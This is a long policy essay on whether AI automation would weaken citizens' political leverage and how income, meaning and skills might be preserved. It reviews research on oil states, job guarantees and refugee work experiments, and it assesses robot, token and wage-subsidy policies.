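Masi and Ricciuti's *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that had a sudden change in oil wealth with weighted averages of similar countries that had none. Oil reduced democracy in most of the 12 in the long run, but not in those that were already highly democratic. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that oil hasn't transformed Guyana's politics as the resource curse would predict, although production began only in 2019.

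Governments that don't need their citizens' work can still be generous to them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that the threat of revolt explains why some oil-rich rulers, including Oman's, built welfare states. Omanis' public services improved greatly, but they did not gain the power to replace their ruler.

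The evidence from oil is fairly reassuring for established democracies that come to rely on AI for much of their revenue. It is less reassuring about full automation, because even oil states need people as soldiers, police and officials. Norway also gets only about 30% of its government revenue from oil, so it still depends heavily on other taxpayers. A state that got all its revenue from AI and used machines to defend itself would need its citizens less than any oil state does.

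The effect may also depend on who receives the income from AI. If companies keep most of it, governments will depend on a few companies for taxes instead of millions of workers. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. A steep rise in that share would be an early sign that governments were becoming less dependent on workers.

### A general strike

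A strike against a single firm costs the employer money, while a general strike puts pressure on the government by stopping much of the economy. Suppose a country produces 100 a month, the government takes 30% of all income in tax, and every worker goes on strike. The table compares an economy where labour produces 60% of output, roughly its share of income in the United States, with one where it produces 5%.

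| Labour's part of output | Can machines run without workers? | Output during the strike | Tax revenue (normally 30) | Owners' income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | 40 | 12 | 28, as usual |
| 60% | No | 0 | 0 | 0 instead of 28 |
| 5% | Yes | 95 | 28.5 | 66.5, as usual |
| 5% | No | 0 | 0 | 0 instead of 66.5 |

Today's economy is closest to the second row, because few machines can run for long without people. Restrepo's model of AGI leads to the third row, because total output in it is what machines produce plus what people produce. Owners in that row are no worse off when people stop working, because the wages they save equal the output they lose.

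Suppose the strikers can stay on strike indefinitely and want a benefit that would cost the government 10 a month. A government that cared only about its budget would give in if labour produced 60% of output, because even in the first row the strike costs it 18 a month. In the third row, the strike costs it only 1.5, so it would refuse. It could also pressure the strikers by stopping any payments they lived on.

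In the fourth row, labour earns only 5% of income but can still stop the whole economy. A small group might have this power if it did the last essential work that machines couldn't do. But its members might use that power only for themselves, and the government would have a strong reason to automate their jobs.

People could earn a good living and still have very little political leverage. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* points out that a strike by podcasters, fitness instructors and personal chefs would change nothing. Customers would miss them, but food and electricity would still arrive. Relational work that made up 40% of income might give people less leverage over the government than a 5% share earned by the only people who could repair the power grid.

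One objection is that rich countries haven't become more authoritarian as their workers moved from factories and farms into services. The essay replies that lorry drivers and dockers can still paralyse a country such as France, and that office workers benefit from this leverage. But the essay acknowledges that this explanation is hard to test, because it predicts no change until machines take over the last vital jobs.

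### Votes, courts, ownership and disruption

People can vote whether or not their labour is needed, but someone has to enforce the result. If a president loses an election and refuses to leave, soldiers, police and officials have to decide whom to obey. If machines did those jobs, a president who controlled them might be able to stay. Automating the army and police could therefore be a greater danger to voters than automating offices and factories. Courts also rely on others to enforce their decisions. A judge can rule that the government owes people their pensions, but can't make it pay if officials ignore the ruling and nobody can put pressure on them.

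Competition between countries might not protect democracy either. According to research that von Knebel cites, income per person rises by about 20% after a country becomes democratic, and democracies have tended to win their wars. These advantages could shrink if they came from educated citizens, committed soldiers and better-informed decisions, because AI might give autocracies the same benefits.

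If a few people owned the AI capital that generated nearly all income, they would also have more to fear from voters. The political scientist Carles Boix has argued that elites stand to lose more from democracy the richer they are relative to everyone else, because a poorer majority can vote to redistribute their wealth. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* warns of a vicious circle in which inequality gives elites more political influence, which weakens democracy and leaves it less able to reduce inequality.

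If ownership were more widespread, people would have an income that didn't depend on government payments. But ownership gives people political leverage only if they can withhold what they own or move it elsewhere. A large investor can threaten to build a data centre in another country, while someone with a few shares can't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests giving people leverage similar to workers' power to withhold their labour. That would work only if people could stop the machines, not just receive a share of the profits.

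Property rights also depend on the state. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that people who neither produced anything nor made any decisions might not keep their property rights in practice, though he doesn't think they would certainly lose them. People can also keep a formal right after losing the power that came with it. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, for example, but the King has no say in how the government spends them. But British monarchs lost that power largely through civil war and revolution, so the owners of AI would probably notice if they were losing theirs.

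People could still protest, block roads or revolt. Boix, in *AI and democracy*, expects AI to make governments better able to monitor and repress people, and Kulveit and colleagues think a government might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. A government that could do this would have little to fear from people whose work it didn't need, unless it could still lose an election.

Political protections are therefore easier to secure while governments still need people. *Position* (2026) argues, for example, that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. But a later government that no longer had to worry about voters could repeal such a tax. Early limits on who can command automated police and soldiers might last longer, because they would make it harder for a government to ignore an election.

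## Arguments for and against preserving human roles

People who want to keep humans in jobs that machines could do usually argue that jobs provide income, political leverage, meaning, or skills that society would regret losing. These arguments can support different policies. A government could preserve existing jobs such as lorry driving, guarantee everyone some paid role, or support unpaid activities such as coaching, choirs and looking after relatives. Ruan distinguishes the loss of paid tasks from the loss of roles that people value, and wants economists to assess what replaces each thing a job provides, as well as counting jobs.

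### Jobs as a source of income

The argument from income has three premises:

1. Most people live on their wages.
2. Machines that could do every job would take away much of that income.
3. People would have no other income as large or as secure.

The first is true today and the second is plausible but uncertain. The third depends largely on what governments do.

Suppose a job pays £30,000 a year and a machine could do it for £10,000. Automating the job saves the firm £20,000, so continuing to pay the worker in full would take another £10,000 from somewhere. The worker would then have a year of free time, and society gains if that time is worth more than £10,000, either to the worker or in another job. As machines get cheaper, this threshold falls towards zero, and keeping the job becomes a way of paying someone an income while using up their time.

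The main alternatives to wages are a basic income, a public wealth fund and shared ownership of compute. A basic income is a regular payment to every adult, usually funded by taxes. With a public wealth fund, the government owns shares and other assets and pays out the returns. Restrepo, whom Lichtenberg quotes, suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the income from it.

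A basic income of £40,000 would take 80% of all income in a country where income averages £50,000 per adult. If automation raised that average to £500,000, the same payment would take 8%. A generous basic income is therefore realistic only after substantial growth, which is a problem if wages fall before output has risen much.

A fund could start earlier. To pay each adult £40,000 a year indefinitely at a real return of 4%, it would need £40,000 ÷ 0.04 = £1 million per adult. The last column shows what a government would have to put in each year to build the fund over 20 years, if it reinvested all the returns.

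| Real return | Fund needed per adult | Yearly contribution per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | £2,000,000 | £82,300 |
| 4% | £1,000,000 | £33,600 |
| 8% | £500,000 | £10,900 |

Norway's oil fund, the largest of its kind, holds a little over £250,000 for each resident. At 4%, that would pay each of them about £11,000 a year. Few countries could save even that much per person out of today's income. But AI might raise the return on capital, in which case a fund would grow faster and a smaller one could pay the same income.

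A fund that pays out its whole return doesn't grow, so its recipients fall behind as the economy grows. If the return is 8% and the economy grows by 5% a year, the fund can pay out only 3% of its value each year and still keep pace. To pay each adult £40,000 in the first year, it would need £1.33 million per adult.

Income from owning compute would grow automatically with the economy, as long as people kept the same fraction of the compute. In the earlier example of desk work and site work, 100 workers earned 5 each when the economy had a million units of compute. If together they had also owned 1% of the compute, each would have received another 5. With ten million units, the same 1% would pay each worker 50, while the wage would still be 5.

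None of these incomes is completely safe. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend must compete for funding in each annual budget. Shares in people's own names are harder for a government to take back, but people short of money may sell them early and cheaply. Relying on private saving would leave many people out. Lichtenberg reports an estimate by Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, that 40% of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets.

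A defender of jobs could reply that a wage is safer than a dividend because an employer who stops paying loses the work, but this is true only while the employer needs the work. Someone whose job a machine could do for nothing would keep it only because of a law, a contract or the employer's goodwill, and a government could abolish that job about as easily as it could cut a dividend. People's need for income is therefore a good reason to protect wages until they have another income, but a poor reason to preserve jobs permanently.

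### Jobs as a source of power

According to the argument from power, governments treat people well partly because they need people's work, and full automation would end that need. If so, keeping people employed would not preserve their influence unless their work was still needed. For example, if a million people in unnecessary government jobs went on strike, the government would save their wages and lose nothing.

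The argument is much stronger for soldiers, police and election officials, because they can refuse an illegal order. That ability is useful to everyone else even if machines would do the rest of the job better. The same people could also refuse legal orders or stage a coup, but democracies already live with that risk. The argument supports keeping humans in a fairly small number of posts, and does not apply to accountants or lorry drivers.

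### Jobs as a source of meaning

The argument from meaning is that paid jobs give most adults things they need besides money, such as company and a sense of being useful, and that nothing else would provide these as widely.

Much of the argument that work gives people more than an income goes back to Marie Jahoda and her colleagues' study of Marienthal, an Austrian factory town that lost its only large employer in the Great Depression. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes a woman there who had lost her job: "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive". Jahoda later argued that employment has five "latent" functions besides providing an income: it structures people's time, brings them into contact with others outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a recognised place in society and keeps them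 active.

The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog give a similar list in *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016): excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. They argue that a just society should care about who gets these goods, partly because most people have to work for a living and have little chance to find them elsewhere. That reason would weaken if machines did the work and people had an unconditional income, because they would have far more time to look for these goods outside a job.

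Restrepo is more pessimistic. In a passage Lichtenberg quotes, he writes that "Work gave people the sense that they would be missed." He argues that the economy would collapse today if half the workforce stopped turning up, but would barely be affected after AGI. This is true of workers as a group, though it exaggerates how much the economy depends on each of them now. If one cashier leaves, the supermarket hires another. The people who would miss the cashier are mostly colleagues, regular customers and family, and they could also miss someone who had no job. AGI would take away workers' knowledge that they belong to a group others depend on.

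John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, thinks people would be better off without work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he defines work as activity that people do for economic reward, and argues that it is bad for most of them. He says employers have too much control over workers' lives, jobs are increasingly insecure, the rewards are unfairly distributed, work takes over people's time, and many people don't enjoy their jobs. Individuals can't easily escape these problems by changing jobs, so he welcomes automation.

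Danaher thinks free time wouldn't solve everything. If machines also made scientific discoveries and solved social problems, what people did would have little connection to what happened in the world. One of his answers is a life built around games, broadly understood to include many skilled pursuits. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". People can develop skills, make friends and show courage in a game even if the result makes no difference to anyone else.

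Research on retirement offers some support for Danaher. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, in *Changing Identity* (2014), found that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they had no job before or after. The likely explanation is that society expects unemployed people, but not pensioners, to work. If so, part of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to meet that expectation, and that part would shrink in a society where hardly anyone worked.

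However, most pensioners worked for decades, and other people may respect them for it. A 25-year-old who had never been needed for anything might feel quite different. Danaher's complaints about work are also partly an argument for better jobs. A basic income might remove much of the domination and insecurity without removing the work, because a person with a secure income could refuse a bad employer.

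### Paid work compared with cash

Employed people tend to be happier than unemployed people, but they also have more money, and happier people may find it easier to get jobs. To separate the effect of work from the effect of pay, Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law stops refugees from taking formal jobs. They assigned whole blocks of the camps at random to one of three groups for eight weeks:

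- The work group recorded what their neighbours were doing, four times a day. They worked about three days a week, for roughly two and a half hours a day, and earned 450 taka a week (about $5.30).
- The cash group received the same amount for answering a five-minute survey each week.
- The control group received 50 taka a week for the survey.

Compared with the control group, work raised an index of psychological and social well-being by 0.21 units. Cash raised it by 0.06, an effect that could easily be due to chance. Work also reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations. In a separate trial in the same camps, a year of weekly counselling reduced it by 0.15.

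Hussam and colleagues then offered the workers a surprise extra week. About 70% were willing to do it for nothing. About 55% would rather work unpaid than receive 200 taka for answering a short survey, although 200 taka was as much as the average refugee had in savings. (The abstract puts this second figure at 66%.)

The clearest change was in how valuable the workers felt to their families, which rose by 0.17 standard deviations more with work than with cash. Among men, work raised this feeling and cash lowered it. A sense of serving the community doesn't seem to have been the main benefit, although the workers believed that aid organisations would use their records to improve services. Working added only about half a conversation a day, and giving some workers a calendar of their shifts made no difference to their well-being. Most of these explanations are tentative, because the experiment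 didn't vary each feature of the job separately.

A larger experiment in the camps tested the same kind of job without pay. For *The Household at Work* (2024), Hsu, Hussam and colleagues recruited 2,513 married couples and offered one spouse six weeks of paid work, cash or unpaid work. A control group received none of these. *Household Preferences for Women's Employment* (Hsu, Hussam and colleagues, 2026) reports that paid work improved well-being by 0.112 standard deviations for men and 0.088 for women. Paid work was clearly better than cash for men, according to IGC's *Impact of employment on wellbeing*. For women, the estimated benefit of paid work was four times that of cash, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Unpaid work had no detectable effect on workers' well-being.

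This seems to conflict with the first experiment, in which most workers were willing to continue without pay. But those workers had already earned eight weeks' wages, and one unpaid week for a familiar employer may feel very different from six unpaid weeks from the start. Workers and their families may also see pay as a sign that the work counts. If so, the benefit comes from combining work and pay, and giving people an income and suggesting they volunteer might not reproduce it. The experiment didn't include a group that received cash and did unpaid work for someone else, which would have tested this directly.

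The benefits also depended on who was expected to work. A husband's paid job improved his wife's well-being by 0.104 standard deviations, about as much as his own, but a wife's job didn't change her husband's well-being. Expectations can shift quickly, though. Fifteen months later, Hsu and colleagues offered each couple a week's work for one of them. About half the men whose wives had worked in the experiment wanted their wives to take it, compared with a quarter of the men who had worked themselves. Some may have thought that whoever had done the job before should do it again, but husbands of women who had worked also saw fewer disadvantages in women's employment generally.

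These experiments are the best evidence that work can be worth more than its pay, but refugee camps are an extreme setting. When the first one began, 78% of participants met the threshold for depression, and a typical man spent two and a half hours a day completely idle. The alternative to work was a long day in a place where people had little money, couldn't move freely and had few ways out. In a rich society with a basic income, work would have to compete with much better alternatives. The jobs were also short, part-time and undemanding, so the results are weak evidence about 40 years of full-time employment.

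### The Marienthal job guarantee

Ninety years after Jahoda's study, the Austrian employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed person in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, evaluated the scheme, which ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Some participants took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but more worked for a new social enterprise, where they renovated furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents. Nobody turned down a job, although they could have done so without losing their benefits.

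Kasy and Lehner matched 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one member of each pair to start four months before the other. In February 2021, when only the early group had begun their jobs, 43 participants answered questions about Jahoda's functions and their finances. The early group scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 for those still waiting. The early group had been employed for only about half the days since the scheme began, so the effect of having a job may be about twice as large as this difference.

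| Part of the score | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|
| Less financial strain | 0.20 |
| Social recognition | 0.14 |
| Activity | 0.11 |
| Social contact | 0.09 |
| Shared purpose | 0.06 |
| Structured time | 0.05 |

The largest difference was in financial strain, which isn't surprising, because monthly income rose from €888 to €1,280. Leaving out this measure reduces the overall difference only from 0.11 to about 0.09. But extra money can also make people more sociable and active, so unlike the refugee trial, the experiment can't separate the effects of work from those of income. The differences on individual measures are uncertain in such a small group. Only those for financial strain and recognition pass the usual 5% threshold, and recognition does so only because the test ignored the possibility of a negative effect.

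Well-being improved too, but anxiety and depression didn't change detectably. A year later, participants still scored 0.13 higher on the same scale than long-term unemployed people in similar towns. Only 30% of the people in those towns answered the survey, although Kasy and Lehner adjusted for differences in age, education and work history.

The jobs don't seem to have displaced others, since short-term unemployment didn't rise. Over the whole scheme, monthly public spending per participant was €1,092, compared with €850 in the other towns. The extra spending up to the end of 2022 was almost exactly equal to the extra income participants received. On these figures, providing the jobs, with their non-financial benefits, cost the public very little more than giving participants the same money would have.

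Participants in Marienthal did work their neighbours wanted, and no machine could have done most of it. Under full automation, a government could still create jobs for everyone, but it might struggle to find useful ones.

### A job that nobody needs done

Suppose a court pays Maya £30,000 a year to transcribe its hearings, though she knows that software would do this more accurately and for free. The court files her transcripts but uses the software's, so her mistakes harm nobody. Knowing this would diminish some of the benefits of her work more than others.

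| Good | What happens if Maya knows |
|---|---|
| Income | It continues as long as the court is willing to pay |
| Structure and activity | They continue, because she still has to turn up |
| Company | It continues if she has colleagues |
| Excellence | It continues if the task is hard enough to be worth mastering |
| Contribution | It disappears |
| Recognition | It depends on what other people know and admire |

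People care whether their work is used. In *Man's Search for Meaning* (2008), Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec paid students to build Lego figures, offering a little less for each one. Students who could see their finished figures lining up on the desk built 10.6 on average, while those who watched the experimenter take each figure apart built 7.2 for the same rates of pay. Watching someone destroy your work is harsher than knowing that a court has filed it, but both show that nobody wanted the result.

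Hussam and colleagues mention contrary research in which 94% of workers in jobs that sociologists consider useless or alienating found their work meaningful. But those workers may well have disagreed with the sociologists, whereas Maya can't disagree that her work is useless, because she knows that the software is better.

The refugee trial suggests that recognition matters more than contribution, since workers benefited mostly from higher standing in their families and little from serving the community. Maya might keep that benefit if her family respected her for earning a living. If they came to see the job as a disguised handout, her position would be more like that of the men who received cash. Researchers could test this in a future trial by telling some workers at the start that nobody will read their records.

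A simpler test is to offer Maya the £30,000 whether or not she does the transcribing. If she stays, the job is worth something to her and costs society nothing beyond what it would have paid her anyway. If she leaves, the requirement to turn up was making her worse off. Suits's definition helps explain the difference, because doing an unnecessary task by choice is a kind of game, while doing it to avoid losing her income is closer to a punishment. Even a free choice could mislead, though, if Maya stayed only because her neighbours looked down on people without jobs.

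Sport passes this test easily. Winning a race is no less an achievement for a runner who knows that a motorbike is faster, because the point is to see what a person can do. The runner also contributes something if people enjoy watching. But a race needs rules that keep motorbikes out and an audience that cares about those rules, and work such as transcription has almost no audience.

Craft is a less certain case. A potter can still excel at a difficult glaze and take pride in it even if a factory could make a better bowl, because the potter's standard is what human hands can do. But the potter contributes something to others only if someone wants the bowl more because a person made it. Otherwise pottery is still a good hobby, but the potter has no customers, and a public salary for making the bowls would raise the same questions as Maya's.

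In care work, the case for keeping a human role depends mostly on whether the patient wants a person. If a lonely patient values a nurse's company, a machine can't do the whole job better. But if the task is reading a scan, the patient only wants the right answer, and a machine makes fewer mistakes, keeping a person in charge would make patients sicker so that staff could have meaningful work. Keeping human players in sport doesn't harm anyone in this way, and people who buy handmade goods choose to accept the drawbacks. The argument from meaning can justify paying someone for needless work, but it can't justify giving other people worse treatment.

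### Skills and accountability

The last argument is about what society would lose if people stopped doing certain jobs. It has four premises:

1. Automated systems will sometimes fail, or someone will misuse them.
2. People will then have to notice, take over or answer for the result.
3. They can do this only if they have kept up their skills by practising.
4. A firm has too little reason to pay for that practice, because most of the benefit goes to others.

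There is some evidence for the third premise. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. When the same doctors worked without it, they found at least one growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall. Skills may matter to people's own lives as well as to safety, and Ruan cites Ferdman's argument that losing them is a structural threat to human flourishing.

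One objection is that the need for human backup justifies keeping some skilled people, not whole occupations. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the software running a power grid will fail in a way that only people can repair. The damage would be £10 billion without trained operators and £2 billion with them, so having them would reduce expected damage by 1% of £8 billion, or £80 million a year. If each operator costs £80,000 a year including training, the country should pay for up to 1,000 of them. They could practise on simulators and let the software run the grid on ordinary days, so consumers wouldn't suffer from slower or less accurate work.

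However, simulators are better at maintaining skills than at creating them. Experts usually start as juniors doing routine work, and American employers have been hiring fewer young people for the jobs that AI can do. If firms stop training juniors now, there may be no experts to keep in reserve in 20 years. That is a reason to pay for training places even where the trainees' work isn't needed. The trainees would also have a better answer than Maya if asked what their work was for.

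The argument for keeping human operators in reserve also weakens as machines improve. If other machines become better than people at detecting and repairing failures, the operators will help only when all the machines fail together or work against their owners' interests. These cases might be rare, but they could also be the most dangerous. The damage they would do is much harder to estimate than the damage from a power cut, so it is hard to tell how many operators would be enough.

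Accountability can require a person even when human skill would not improve the result. Ruan cites work by Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari on why efficiency can't substitute for democratic legitimacy. A citizen who loses a benefit or goes to prison may be entitled to a decision by someone who can explain it and whom voters can ultimately remove.

Critics can reply that holding someone responsible doesn't require a person to do the task. The law can make a company pay for the harm its machines cause, and a minister can answer for an automated benefits system. Having a human approve a machine's decisions may even weaken accountability. An official who signs off 300 decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, which is too little time to check them properly, but the official can still be blamed for the mistakes. Accountability therefore justifies human roles only if the people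 in them have the time, knowledge and authority to overrule the machine. This would be expensive and would mean fewer decisions per official. It makes most sense for decisions such as imprisonment or the use of force, where people need someone they can challenge.

### Existing jobs, paid roles and unpaid activity

Some jobs may be worth preserving because they maintain skills, make a person answerable for decisions or are held by people who could refuse an illegal order, but these reasons apply to a limited number of jobs. The argument from meaning doesn't depend on people keeping their current jobs. Participants in Marienthal benefited from new jobs that suited their health, interests and family commitments, and some of them proposed the projects themselves. A government that wanted to preserve meaning could let transcription be automated and help Maya find other work that she was good at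 and that people wanted.

Guaranteeing everyone a paid role has the best evidence behind it, but that evidence is small in scale. The Marienthal scheme had 112 eligible people in a municipality where most adults already had ordinary jobs, so participants were joining a group that their neighbours respected. If half the population had guaranteed jobs, and everyone knew that machines could do them better, the jobs might earn people much less respect. A guarantee that paid more than a basic income would also pressure people to take roles they didn't want, which would bring back some of what Danaher dislikes about work.

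Unpaid activity would give people the most freedom, and it is probably what most of them would be left with if governments preserved no jobs. The unpaid arm of the refugee experiment suggests that it may not be enough. But those participants did a task that researchers had designed, in a place where people badly needed money, which is very different from choosing to run a football club on a secure income. Unpaid activity would also be different if hardly anyone had a paid job, since nobody could then look down on volunteers for not having one. No experiment can recreate those conditions while most adults still work for a living.

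## Taxes, subsidies and research choices that raise demand for labour

A government could try to make ordinary employers want more workers, instead of creating jobs itself. It could make automation more expensive, make labour cheaper, or support research into tools that make workers more useful. All three can raise pay while people still do some work better than machines. Once machines can do everything cheaply, taxes and subsidies can keep people in work only at a very high cost, and new tools mostly can't keep them in work at all.

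### How taxes favour machines

Suppose a worker will do a job for £24 an hour after tax. A machine could do it for £29, of which £23 covers wear, power and repairs and £6 is the return that investors require. Without taxes, a firm would hire the worker. But Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that American taxes take between 25.5% and 33.5% of what labour earns. Taxes took about 10% of the return on equipment and software in the 2010s, and 5% after a 2017 reform.

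| Taxes | Hourly cost of the worker | Hourly cost of the machine | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £24.00 | £29.00 | Worker |
| 25% on wages, 5% on returns | £32.00 | £29.32 | Machine |
| 25% on both | £32.00 | £31.00 | Machine |
| 18.22% on wages, 26.65% on returns | £29.35 | £31.18 | Worker |

In the second row, which is close to the American position, the firm buys the machine even though the machine uses £29 of resources to save £24 of a worker's time. Equal rates don't solve the problem, because the tax on labour applies to the whole wage while the tax on capital applies only to the £6 return. The last row uses the rates that Acemoglu and colleagues calculate as best for the United States. Their rate for labour is lower because other problems in the job market already hold employment down.

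The example exaggerates the effect somewhat. Workers may accept lower take-home pay instead of passing the whole tax on to employers, and the machine's price already includes tax on the wages of the people who built it.

A law passed in 2025 widened the gap again by permanently allowing American firms to deduct the full price of equipment and software in the year they buy it. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) puts the tax on the return from new corporate investment at 3.3% for equipment and 1.8% for software, down from 10.8% and 13–20% just before the law. Servers, networking gear and cooling equipment qualify, according to Quartz, so the rule covers much of what goes into a data centre. The Congressional Research Service expects a fairly small rise in business investment, of about 1.4%.

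Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that moving from the taxes of the 2010s to the best rates would raise employment by 4.02% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. Welfare would rise by much less, equivalent to 0.38% more consumption, because people who took the extra jobs would give up time they also valued.

If the government can't change its main taxes, they recommend a separate automation tax of 10.15% on machines that do work people are still relatively good at. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than about 10%. The machine in the second row cuts the cost by 8%, so the worker would keep the job. Employment would rise by 1.14%, and the economy would lose little output because automating such tasks saves little.

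ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, objects that higher taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth. This is a stronger objection to a tax on all equipment than to a tax on automation. A crane makes builders more productive, and they would not start lifting girders by hand if cranes cost 10% more. But a tax office would struggle to distinguish machines that replace workers from machines that help them. The same software might replace a clerk at one firm and help a clerk at another, and both firms would have a reason to say it helps, since that would avoid the tax.

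### Why the best robot tax is small or temporary

Economists usually advise governments against taxing machines as a way to help workers. They argue that governments should let firms produce as cheaply as possible and then share out the proceeds. The difficulty is that governments can see what people earn but not why.

For example, a clerk on £15 an hour earns £600 in a 40-hour week. If the government topped up the income of everyone who earned £600, an engineer on £60 an hour could cut her hours to 10 and claim the same help. If a robot tax changed their hourly pay to £16 and £50, the engineer would have to work nearly 13 hours to earn as much as the clerk. Cutting her hours to claim the help would then be less attractive, so the government could afford to be more generous.

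Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, use this reasoning to calculate the best robot tax for the United States. In their 2020 revision it is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the third, and zero after that. The tax helps older people in routine jobs, who can't change occupation in this model. A permanent tax would give younger people, who can still choose other work, less reason to do so. Later governments would be tempted to bring the tax back, because there would always be workers in routine jobs who could no longer switch.

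Bill Gates has argued for a robot tax on different grounds, to replace the income tax that displaced workers would have paid. Rebelo and colleagues find this unnecessary because automation in their model raises output and total tax revenue.

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) uses evidence on how industrial robots affected pay at different income levels to estimate the best tax rate on robots. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports that rate as between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. Costinot and Werning's April 2022 draft gave a range of 3.8% to 6.4%, so the exact figure isn't very reliable, but neither version supports a large tax. The rate is low partly because robots had modest effects (one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%) and partly because income tax already reduces inequality. It could fall further as robots spread, since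 each additional robot would probably change relative pay less.

The evidence on robots comes from 1990 to 2007, so we can't infer the right tax rate for AI from it. If AI widened pay gaps more than robots did, the best rate would be higher. But in Costinot and Werning's formula, the best rate is lower for a technology that takes up more of the economy, if its effect on pay is the same, because the tax then distorts more spending. AI already accounts for far more spending than industrial robots did.

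A temporary tax on automation can also give workers time to adjust. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, study Americans in routine jobs, whose incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and took until about 2025 to recover. Only 2.7% of these workers moved to unaffected jobs each year, and at that rate half would still be in their old jobs after 25 years. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best policy would have been a tax of 7.5–10% from 1985 to 1995, phased out afterwards. Automation made these workers 1–3% worse off over their lifetimes, but with the tax they would have lost nothing or gained up to 1%.

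In Lehr and Restrepo's model, pay in an affected job equals the cost of having a machine do it. If that cost is £20 for an hour of data entry, a 10% tax raises a clerk's pay to £22 and brings in £2 for every hour the machines work. Slower technical progress would be a worse way to protect the clerk. If the machine were less efficient and cost £22 to run, the clerk would still earn £22, but the extra £2 would go on running the machine instead of to the government. They find no overall benefit from slowing progress itself in this case, even if the government doesn't tax automation.

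Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue for slowing automation even if the government doesn't care about inequality. Many displaced workers will earn more later but can't borrow against that income, so they are short of money early on. Firms have no reason to consider this when they decide how fast to automate. The best tax on automation in their model starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, half of the automation takes 22 years instead of 16. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%.

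Both arguments for delay depend on displaced workers eventually finding better jobs. If machines could do those jobs too, a temporary tax would only postpone the loss.

### A tax on AI tokens

Taxing AI is harder than taxing robots, because a company can run AI in one country for customers in another. *Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. If a customer's bill is $1 and the tax rate is 10%, the AI company would pay $0.10 to the government of the customer's country. A company therefore couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centre, and countries with no AI companies of their own would also receive revenue. AI companies with revenue below a threshold would be exempt.

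The tax would apply only to final use. Someone who asked a chatbot for legal advice would pay it, but a law firm that replaced its clerks with AI would not, because the firm uses the AI to produce a service it sells. Exempting business use is standard advice for consumption taxes because it avoids taxing the same product several times. But the exemption also means the tax would have little effect on whether employers chose people or AI, although *Position* presents it as a form of robot tax. Extending the tax to businesses would influence that choice but also raise the cost of AI that helps employees.

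AI companies would probably pass part of the tax on to their customers. Suppose a service costs $1 to provide and a customer values it at $1.05. If the tax raises the price to $1.10, the customer stops buying, so the $0.05 gain disappears and the government collects no tax from the sale. Higher prices could also make AI unaffordable for people on tight budgets.

Measuring tokens is difficult too. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number also varies between languages. Some models produce reasoning that customers never see. A company could under-report its tokens or secretly use a cheaper model. *Position* suggests checking cloud providers' records, then applying a standard charge based on average use and, as a last resort, inspecting the model itself. It concedes that nobody has yet found a reliable way to do the first two.

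Because the tax is a percentage of the bill, ordinary sales records might be enough to calculate it when customers pay by the token. They would be less useful if AI were free or part of a wider subscription. Companies that run models on their own computers may have no bill from an AI provider, which would be a serious gap if the tax covered business use. *Position* proposes tracking these companies through an international register of advanced chips. A tax on computing operations might be easier to check, but if better software halved the computing needed for a piece of work, the tax on that work would also halve.

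Even if the tax depended on where customers were, AI companies might move their headquarters and research to countries with lower taxes. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies, and it could do the same over a token tax. *Position* argues that countries acting together could resist that pressure. It also suggests waiting until AI profits are very large before phasing in the tax, which seems to conflict with its warning that governments should act before they lose the incentive to do so. A government could reconcile the two by passing the law early and setting the profit level at which the tax would begin.

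### Who gains from a wage subsidy

A wage subsidy makes labour cheaper for employers because the government pays part of each worker's wage. Cutting payroll taxes has a similar effect. If AI can do a job for £15 an hour, and the government pays employers £5 for every hour that a person does it instead, an employer can pay a person up to £20 an hour before AI costs less.

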